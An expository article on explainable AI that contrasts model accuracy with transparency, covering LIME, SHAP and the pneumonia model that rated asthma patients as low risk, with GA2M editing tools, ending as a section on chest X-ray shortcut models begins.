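# Transparency in explainable AI and how it differs from accuracy

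## What accuracy measures and what transparency means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that aims to make AI systems' outputs, and how the systems reach them, understandable to people. It deals mostly with machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from examples. For instance, a learning procedure can use records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid to produce a model that predicts whether a new borrower will repay. Early AI systems were easy to understand, but deep neural networks, with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, are not. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that interest in explaining such models did not spread through the research community until 2017.

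Accuracy is how often a model is right. Transparency is the degree to which a person can understand how the model turns its inputs into outputs. A model can be high in one and low in the other, and many XAI researchers hold that transparency matters most and that no accuracy score can replace it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines the two terms side by side and adds that accuracy is a measure "of predictive performance, not of transparency or trustworthiness".

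### What goes into a score

Accuracy is easy to measure. Developers keep some of their examples out of training (the held-out data), run the finished model on them and calculate the percentage it gets right. But high accuracy can be misleading. If only five borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate and useless to a bank.

Partly for that reason, many studies report AUC, short for "area under the curve": the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Take five borrowers, two of whom defaulted. The model gave the defaulters risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and gave the three who repaid 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. In five of them the defaulter has the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The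 model that predicts repayment for everybody ties on every pair, a tie counts as half, and its AUC is 0.5.)

Anyone can compute both numbers from just the model's outputs and the correct answers, without seeing how the model works. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if people who already have such a score still ask how the model works, they must want something the score doesn't measure.

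A small example shows how much it leaves out. Suppose a bank tries two rules for refusing loans on the same 100 past borrowers, whose outcomes it knows. One rule looks only at how much the person already owes, the other only at the person's postcode. Each gets 90 right. The ten errors could fall on any ten of the 100 people, and the number of ways to pick ten people out of 100 is

$$\binom{100}{10}=\frac{100!}{10!\,90!}=17{,}310{,}309{,}456{,}440,$$

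or about 17 trillion. Every answer is either yes or no, so each set of errors corresponds to exactly one full list of answers. A score of 90% is therefore compatible with 17 trillion different lists, and many different rules could produce any one of them. Nobody can work back from "90%" to "debt" or "postcode".

How often the two rules disagree depends on which people they get wrong. If they err on entirely different people, they disagree about 20 of the 100, and the decision for each of those 20 depends on which of two equally accurate rules the bank happened to pick. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this situation, in which one model denies a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, and points out that the applicant may have grounds to question the decision's fairness and objectivity. If the rules err on the same ten people, they give identical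 answers for all 100, so someone can only tell them apart by reading the rules or finding new applicants whose debts and postcodes suggest opposite decisions.

Real models behave the same way. Many models can fit the same data about equally well but differ in other respects, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. They compared networks that put the same input in the same class, and found that networks of similar accuracy may rely on different parts of the input to reach the same answer. This evidence is indirect because it comes from methods that estimate how much each part of an input mattered, and they make no claim about the networks'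 inner workings.

The differences can stay hidden until conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained one image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary test images, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of an eye-disease model likewise varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

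Measuring accuracy on pixelated images also revealed differences between the copies, without anyone looking inside them. The objection to accuracy is therefore an objection to relying on one score from one kind of data, and more tests do help. But someone has to think of the right test first, whereas a person who can read the postcode rule can see what is wrong with it without a test.

### Three kinds of transparency

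Lipton's paper also gave much of the field its terms for transparency. He distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts, and of the training procedure. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) still builds on these terms.

A model is simulatable, or transparent as a whole, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The debt rule qualifies easily because it only compares one number with a limit. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can be much larger than the path any one case takes through it. A tree that asks 20 questions on every path can have over a million endpoints ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$), so a person could follow one applicant's path in a few minutes but could not take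 in the whole tree. Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work of producing a single output.

Decomposability is transparency at the level of a model's parts, which means that a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation represents. In Lipton's example, a point in a decision tree corresponds to the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Bank staff can interpret a weight on income, but not a weight on the third component of a statistical summary of 200 account features. Even readable weights can mislead. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy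 and immune deficiency.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that the learning procedure will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning, whose training methods worked well for reasons that researchers did not understand. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) instead use the term to mean the ability to follow the procedure by which the model generates an output. A method that gives each new case the class of the most similar old case meets their definition, regardless of how it was built.

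It is tempting to read off transparency from the type of model: trees and linear models good, neural networks bad. Lipton warns against this. A deep enough decision tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with a vast number of inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that linear models often match the accuracy of deep networks only when people feed them heavily processed inputs, and then the model gains algorithmic transparency and loses decomposability. (Human beings, he remarks, have none of the three kinds.)

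Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. They regard understandability as the more basic idea, and say it depends on the audience as well as the model. A scoring formula that a credit analyst understands easily may be incomprehensible to a loan applicant.

### Explanations after the fact: LIME and SHAP

A model that people cannot follow is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and to one that its owner keeps secret. In either case, a developer can still offer a post-hoc explanation. This is an account of the model's output, generated afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. It may be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of the input, or a set of similar past cases. Two of the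 best-known methods assign weights to the inputs.

The older of the two is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It relies on the hope that a complicated model behaves simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain one output, the method goes through these steps:

1. Break the input into parts that a person recognises, such as the words of a text or the patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
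2. Make a large number of altered copies (5,000, say), each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that slightly altered copies count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, limited to a handful of parts. The weights in that linear model are the explanation.

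The fit minimizes the sum $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $f$ is the black box, $g$ the simple model, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of parts still present in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original $x$. The method does not use the internal workings of $f$. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will reveal that, and that if the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear fit will be faithful to it.

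Ribeiro and colleagues' main example of what LIME can catch is a classifier that sorts internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94.0% of the held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. ("Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.) They trained a second version after removing many such words, and it got only 88.6% of the held-out posts right. On newly collected web pages about the two subjects, however, the second version scored 69.0% and the first only 57.3%. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at explanations from both classifiers, and most picked the better one, although it had the lower held-out score.

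A second trial provides weaker evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted it before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the same students looked at the same pictures both times, there was no comparison group, and the flaw was very obvious.

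*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which explains a model's prediction for one person by dividing the gap between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. To do this, it uses the Shapley value, an existing method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 20%, and a model that uses both debt and postcode gives one applicant 50%. There are 30 percentage points to share out. Among people with her level of debt, the average prediction is 40%. Among people in her postcode, it is 25%. If debt comes first, it accounts for 20 points and postcode for the remaining 10. If postcode comes first, it accounts for 5 points and debt for 25. SHAP averages over the two orders, so debt gets 22.5 points and postcode 7.5. With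 more inputs the method averages over every possible order, which gives input $i$ the share

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The number of such sets doubles with each added input, so in practice software approximates the sum.

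Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one share per input, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's prediction. A missing input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall.

SHAP's way of dividing a prediction among the inputs gives a unique answer, but that answer does not show how the model works. In a modified version of the example, the model ignores postcode entirely, but people in this applicant's postcode happen to owe more than average. The average prediction for the postcode can still be 25%, because postcode carries information about debt. Given her debts, the prediction is 50% with or without the postcode. Postcode therefore gets 5 points if it is added before debts and none if it is added after, so its SHAP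 value is 2.5 points even though the model never uses it. Lundberg and Lee also describe a shortcut calculation that treats the inputs as independent, which gives postcode zero here. An applicant who suspects that her address counted against her would want to know which calculation the bank used.

None of this is needed for a simple model, because, as Lundberg and Lee put it, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

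### Disclosure is a different thing

Outside technical XAI, and sometimes within it, "transparency" often means openness about a system, such as publishing its training data, its test results or the name of its owner. This is better called disclosure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses "transparency" in this sense and gives an example of explanation without disclosure. A vendor's product may mark the regions of a tissue slide that drew the model's attention, while the vendor withholds the model's design and the make-up of the patient group in the training data. A hospital then gets an explanation with every slide but still cannot check whether the model was trained on data from patients like its own.

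*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about language models, counts published parameters and documentation as transparency and treats interpretability separately. A company could publish all of a model's parameters without showing readers why it gave a particular answer. A bank's one-line debt rule is about as simulatable as a model can be, but an applicant learns nothing from it if the bank keeps it secret. Outsiders therefore need disclosure to make use of even a simple model, and disclosure isn't enough for a complicated one. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that the overlapping meanings of these terms cause considerable confusion about what AI systems must provide and to whom.

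### Why transparency might come first

The argument for putting transparency at the centre of XAI starts with goals that nobody has managed to express as a formula. An employer wants a hiring model that finds productive people and also behaves ethically and legally. Productivity can be measured roughly, but developers typically cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality, as Lipton observes, and a model can score well while failing at both. A person who can read the model can apply standards that no one has written down. Few loan officers could define an unfair proxy for ethnicity mathematically, but many would recognise one in a list of refused postcodes.

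Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations do not offer the same benefit as a transparent model. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise people could discard the model and keep the explanation. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which one. *Transparency as Answerability* argues more generally that explanations must be true of the underlying process to provide the benefits people want from them, such as fairness, safety and the chance to contest a decision. On this view, the other aims of XAI depend on transparency, and unfaithful explanations are worse than none, even when they are pleasant to read.

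To contest a decision, a person needs to know the reasons for it. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for this only if it rests on claims that could turn out to be false and there is a way to change the decision if they do. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she owes 12,000 euros, she can produce a letter showing that she paid off the debt in March. She would have nothing to dispute if the bank told her only that its model is 90% accurate. Rudin points out that a judge who can read a risk model can see which facts it leaves out and allow for them. With only the model's score, the judge cannot tell whether a given fact has already been counted.

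Repair is a less clear-cut case. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers looked at LIME explanations of the flawed newsgroup classifier and struck out words that seemed irrelevant. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the new web pages. The workers had to know what the model based its answers on, but an approximate account was enough.

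Choosing between systems is hard when the more transparent one is less accurate, though how often that happens is disputed. In *Transparent AI*, a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call transparency foundational. They imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases but explains nothing, and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. Most people concerned, they write, would hesitate to trust the tool. That may be true, but they cite no survey, and the physician would make 130 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. If the 2% rate held for the patients the tool will be used on, it would be difficult to justify those extra mistakes for the sake of an explanation. The example is persuasive only to the extent that people doubt the 2%, and the newsgroup classifier with its 94% accuracy is a reason to doubt such figures. Lipton cautions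 against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods.

### Useful explanations that leave the mechanism alone

Some researchers deny that an explanation has to reveal how the model works. Lipton takes this view seriously. Doctors justify a treatment by pointing to similar cases, and a diagnostic model that retrieves similar cases may help a doctor in the same way without revealing how it reached its result. People also explain their decisions, though the processes they use to decide and to explain may be separate.

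A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed 2,000 euros less. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues hold that such explanations are sufficient. They give the applicant something to act on, and the model's owner can keep its workings secret. They must still be true of the model's behaviour, which anyone with access to the model can check by entering the changed figures. But they may be incomplete, because often several quite different changes would each reverse the decision, and the applicant usually hears about only one. The explanation about the 2,000 euros can be true even if the model would also have approved the same person with the same debts at a better address.

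*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* distinguishes trust from reliance. Experts can test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and people can then rely on the system because of its record, without any explanation of its internals. This is sensible when the answer soon becomes known, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. It works less well for a refused loan, because nobody finds out whether the person would have repaid.

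The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to give the different camps a common framework. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for systems that people intend or require to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
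- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough. (A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.)

The third principle distinguishes decision accuracy, which is whether a model's output is right, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes how the model reached that output. The two can vary independently. A bank may rightly refuse a loan to someone who would have defaulted, but cite his debts when the model based its decision on his postcode. It may also wrongly refuse a reliable borrower and accurately explain why. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation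 accuracy. One approach is to delete the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes as much as it should.

They also accept that the second and third principles are in tension. A full account of a system's processing may be accurate but useless to most readers, while a tornado warning explains almost nothing but gives the people in its path what they need.

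Phillips and colleagues then apply the same four principles to people, who do poorly, especially on the third. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants are shown an option they did not choose, fail to notice, and give reasons for choosing it. A loan officer's stated reasons may therefore be no truer than a bad post-hoc explanation. This is a reason not to demand more of machines than of people, but it also shows an advantage of a transparent model. Anyone who has the debt rule can check a stated reason against it, which is impossible with the loan officer.

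## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a team of doctors and computer scientists based mainly in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The team decided not to use the most accurate one, a neural network, on patients because a more readable model contained a dangerous pattern that the network had probably picked up too: it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Ribeiro and colleagues could expose the flaw in their newsgroup classifier by running it on new web pages, but an equivalent test of the pneumonia network would have meant sending seriously ill people home to see whether they died.

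### Who could safely stay at home

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the cost of treating a US pneumonia case in 1994 at $7,517 in hospital and at most $421 outside it. People with mild pneumonia are also more comfortable at home, and hospitals are risky for anyone with a weak immune system. The team therefore wanted a model that would estimate each patient's risk on arrival, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics.

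The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All the patients had been in hospital, so to use the predictions for deciding who could stay at home, the team had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption, which they stated openly, led to the problem with asthma patients.

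One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for "if-then" rules. One rule it produced was that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the ideal model would be simple enough for a doctor to work through on paper.

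They also found that accuracy was a bad guide. Their most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it rated nearly everybody low-risk, and 422 of the 4,305 people in that group died. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. A set of rules that achieved this put 1,521 patients in the group, of whom 15 died. Its accuracy was only 44.6%, because it classed thousands of eventual survivors as high-risk. The team therefore judged models by the death rate in the low-risk group, which was a much better measure but still did not reveal the problem with asthma.

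The figures that people usually cite for the network's advantage, an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability), match results from the project's other dataset. That dataset had 2,287 patients, including some whom doctors had treated at home, and the models predicted any "dire outcome", such as death or a severe complication. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 results give reason to doubt the size of the gap. Logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.829 after training on only 800 of them, which suggests that something went wrong in the larger run. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851. The network, actually an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, scored 0.863, which was not significantly better than the rules. On the larger dataset, Cooper and colleagues found in 1997 that the error rates of all eight models were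 within one percentage point of each other. The team gave up some accuracy by rejecting the network, but perhaps not much.

### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the networks, told the story in a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but, after some thought, said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that asthma patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

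The rule described the records accurately, but following it would have been dangerous. Asthma patients were at low risk because hospitals treated them as high-risk cases, and sending them home on the model's recommendation would have taken away the care that protected them.

Logistic regression had the same problem, but the team could see the negative weight on asthma and easily change it to zero or a positive number. They could also have repaired the network by retraining it without the asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or recording every asthma patient as a death (which would have mixed up intensive care with dying). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that they rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and did well, for example, the network might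 have recommended sending them home. The rule learner might have missed a pattern like that, since its models were less accurate and may have left out things the network used. The team decided to go ahead only with models they could read, even at a lower AUC.

The researchers reasonably inferred that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have checked this without understanding the network, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and comparing the predictions. They could even have run a similar check on each of the 46 inputs. But a network can also respond to combinations of inputs, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. The objection to the network is therefore weaker for single inputs than the story suggests, but stronger for combinations.

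A readable model, the Pneumonia Severity Index, did reach the clinic. Michael Fine, a physician on the project, and his colleagues published it in 1997. It is based on a logistic regression with 20 variables and sorts patients into five risk classes. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, two US medical societies prefer the index in their guidelines for deciding which patients to hospitalize, and its recommendation for the two lowest classes is home treatment. Cooper and colleagues also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions of mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

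### The same patients, twenty years later

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using a newer kind of readable model. They kept the 46 inputs and the original 70:30 split between training and test patients.

Their model belongs to a family that statisticians developed in the 1980s, generalised additive models (GAMs). Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so each extra year of age must change the score by the same amount. A GAM gives each input a curve instead, which can be flat up to 50 and steep after 70. A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs of inputs and called the result GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome it has the form

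$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline shared by all patients, $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the term for the pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which Caruana and colleagues call the risk score. A person can view each curve as a line graph and each pair term as a heat map.

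The program first fits the best model it can from single inputs, building each curve out of many small decision trees. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and adds the top few. For pneumonia it added 10 of the 1,035 pairs, which made 56 terms in all. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between runs to draw error bars on the graphs.

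They compared the result with two black-box methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine large numbers of decision trees. They also ran all five methods on a second problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUCs were as follows:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
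| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences for pneumonia are small, and with only 451 deaths among the test patients, some of the ordering may be due to chance. But there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy. The table has no neural network, though Caruana said the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. In a second talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), he noted that GA2Ms work best on inputs that people have designed and do worse than deep networks on raw pixels or sound.

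### How to read a term and change it

A prediction is a sum that anyone can check. The baseline in the pneumonia model is about −2.197. If every other term is zero, the probability of death is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{2.197}}\approx 0.10.$$

For a patient aged 86, the age curve adds 0.35, which raises the score to −1.847 and the probability to about 13.6%. If the same patient has a fever above 41.5°C, the temperature curve adds at least 1, which brings the probability to 30% or more. For a patient under 50 without the fever, age contributes −0.27 and the probability is 7.8%. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable because each part has a meaning that a doctor can look up on a graph.

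The asthma term in the new model was negative, as the old rule would suggest. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from the score. Our 86-year-old without a fever but with asthma would have a score of −2.147 and a predicted risk of 10.5%. An editor who sets the asthma term to zero raises this risk to 13.6%, the same as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. An editor who believes that asthma is dangerous can redraw the term so that it adds to the score. Neither change affects any other graph.

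This works partly because Caruana and colleagues shift each graph up or down until its average over the training patients is zero, then adjust the baseline to compensate. Removing a graph therefore doesn't bias predictions towards higher or lower risk overall. If someone removed all 56, the model would predict the average death rate for every patient.

### What else the graphs showed

In the 1990s the team had worried about patterns that nobody had noticed, and the new model revealed some. It assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana added heart disease in a 2017 talk. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, appear to be at lower risk because they get help sooner and receive more aggressive treatment. They recommended investigating before editing the model's terms. The rule learner had produced no rules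 about chest pain or heart disease, so a team that repaired only the asthma problem in the network might have sent patients with those conditions home.

Other graphs revealed problems in how the hospitals had recorded their data. The database used zero both for a normal measurement and for a missing one. Most patients had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gave them lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero, and no recorded value fell between 40 and 120, the range that includes most people's heart rates. If a hospital had connected the model to a monitor that reported a pulse of 80, the model would have used a part of its curve for which it had no data. Testing could not have revealed this, because the test patients' records used the same coding.

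The age graph also has oddities, with risk jumping at about 67 and again at about 86, then appearing to fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump reflects retirement and the resulting changes in insurance, and whether doctors treat people over 85 differently. They thought the fall after 100 was probably not real, since there were very few patients that old. Although the graphs helped them raise these questions, they could not answer them from the graphs alone.

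### Why the repair does not improve the score

Removing the asthma pattern makes the model safer, but it should not raise the AUC and may lower it. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those hospitals treated asthma the same way in both groups. Asthma patients in the test set therefore also tended to survive, so a model that gives them low risk predicts their outcomes better. A developer who chose between the original and the repaired model by their scores would tend to choose the original, which is more dangerous.

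A trial that assigned patients at random to hospital or home could in principle settle the matter, but Cooper and colleagues concluded in 1997 that it would be unethical, because some severely ill people would end up at home. The smaller dataset included people treated at home, but doctors had chosen them, so it could not replace a randomized trial. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice could save the US about $1.5 billion a year. The network had recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, but 132 of them had been in hospital. Nobody knew how those 132 would have fared at home, and the analysis assumed that they would have done equally well.

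Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths should keep it, since patients with asthma will continue to receive intensive care and survive. A hospital that uses the model to decide which patients get a bed must remove it. The model, the data and the AUC are the same in both cases, so the AUC does not show which use is safe. Someone who knows the model's purpose can judge that by reading the asthma term.

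### Three difficulties

The first difficulty is that spotting the error in the graphs depended on doctors, who knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and how hospitals respond to it. Readers without that knowledge might have accepted the term as true, and a wrong term that looked plausible would get past doctors too. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses the same kind of model to control wind turbines, includes a similar warning that a model can be accurate and transparent while its explanations make no sense to an expert. The benefit of transparency therefore depends on how much the experts checking the model know.

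Setting the asthma term to zero may not fully correct the model, because the pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common in people with asthma. If patients who wheeze also get urgent care, the wheezing term may understate the risk they would face without that care. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be worse, because the model could then rely more on wheezing and there would be no asthma graph to reveal the problem. Caruana advises keeping such inputs during training, so that their effects appear in their own graphs, and editing the model afterwards.

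Even then, different sets of graphs can describe the same model. Caruana gives the example of a formula $y=ax+bx$ that has to equal $10x$. Setting $a=10$ and $b=0$ works, but so does $a=100$ and $b=-90$. Similarly, part of the effect of age in a GA2M can move from the age curve into the pair term for age and cancer without changing any predictions. The training procedure limits this by fitting the single curves first. But someone could still appear to repair one graph while cancelling out the edit in another, which Caruana calls cheating.

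Size may be the most serious difficulty. The model that predicted returns to hospital used 3,956 inputs and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed that a doctor can still follow the prediction for one patient by sorting the terms by their effect on that patient's score. One patient had a predicted 93% chance of returning. The six largest terms were all for drugs, including treatments for cancer and chemotherapy nausea. Together they added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. A doctor would quickly recognise from these terms that the patient had cancer that was not responding well.

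Experts may be able to explain one prediction without being able to check the whole model. The team had rejected the network because they could not know what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot carefully examine every term when there are so many, and they suggest starting with the most important ones. But a term that endangers a small group of patients may rank low on a list ordered by effect on overall accuracy. Ranking terms by their largest effect on any single patient would help. The readable model with 56 terms meets the team's objection to the network, but the one with 4,456 meets it only in part.

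### Editing models since 2015

Caruana and colleagues proposed editing the pneumonia model but left building the tools to later work. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents one such tool, GAM Changer, which displays each curve in a web browser and lets users drag it, flatten it or force it to rise steadily. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after every change, shows which groups of patients the change affects, and keeps a history so that users can undo their edits.

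They used the tool on the pneumonia model with a physician in the team. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the sudden rise in risk at 86, and raised the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, which amounts to two people who had survived but whom the edited model predicted would die. The tool also showed that the edit affected 28 patients, who were disproportionately women because women live longer. The physician accepted the small loss of accuracy to avoid the risk of withholding care from very old people on weak evidence.

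Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician had trained it on 26,564 patients, and it had an AUC of 0.865. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that children with temperatures in that range might go untreated. For breathing rates above normal, the physician made only the smallest changes that would stop the risk from falling as the rate rose. A moderately fast rate is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't have sepsis, and a straight line over that part of the curve might have hidden this pattern. Wang and colleagues reported that a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use.

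Engineers and earth scientists also use the method, mostly with a version of GA2M called the explainable boosting machine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to satellite images of storm clouds and notes that an editor can change one stretch of a curve and leave the rest, whereas changing a weight in a linear model alters the predictions for every value of that input. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for correcting a model of how far the ground slides in earthquakes. The procedure changes the curves for inputs whose physics is well understood, without retraining.

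Editing a model can also do harm. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense because such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another would not change the scores without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone in charge of a model could now add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues agree that their safeguards cannot prevent a user from introducing bias or manipulating predictions on purpose.

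## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia models of the 1990s used inputs such as age and asthma, so a doctor could look at the weight on an input and disagree with it. Doctors can't do this with a model that reads X-rays, because its inputs are tens of thousands of pixels and they have no basis for judging the weight on a single pixel. Readable models do worse than deep networks on raw images, so developers of X-ray models have mostly used networks that nobody can read and judged them by their test scores. In 2018 and 2020, two research teams found that some models achieved very high scores partly by recognising where an image came from.

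### How a shortcut earns a high score

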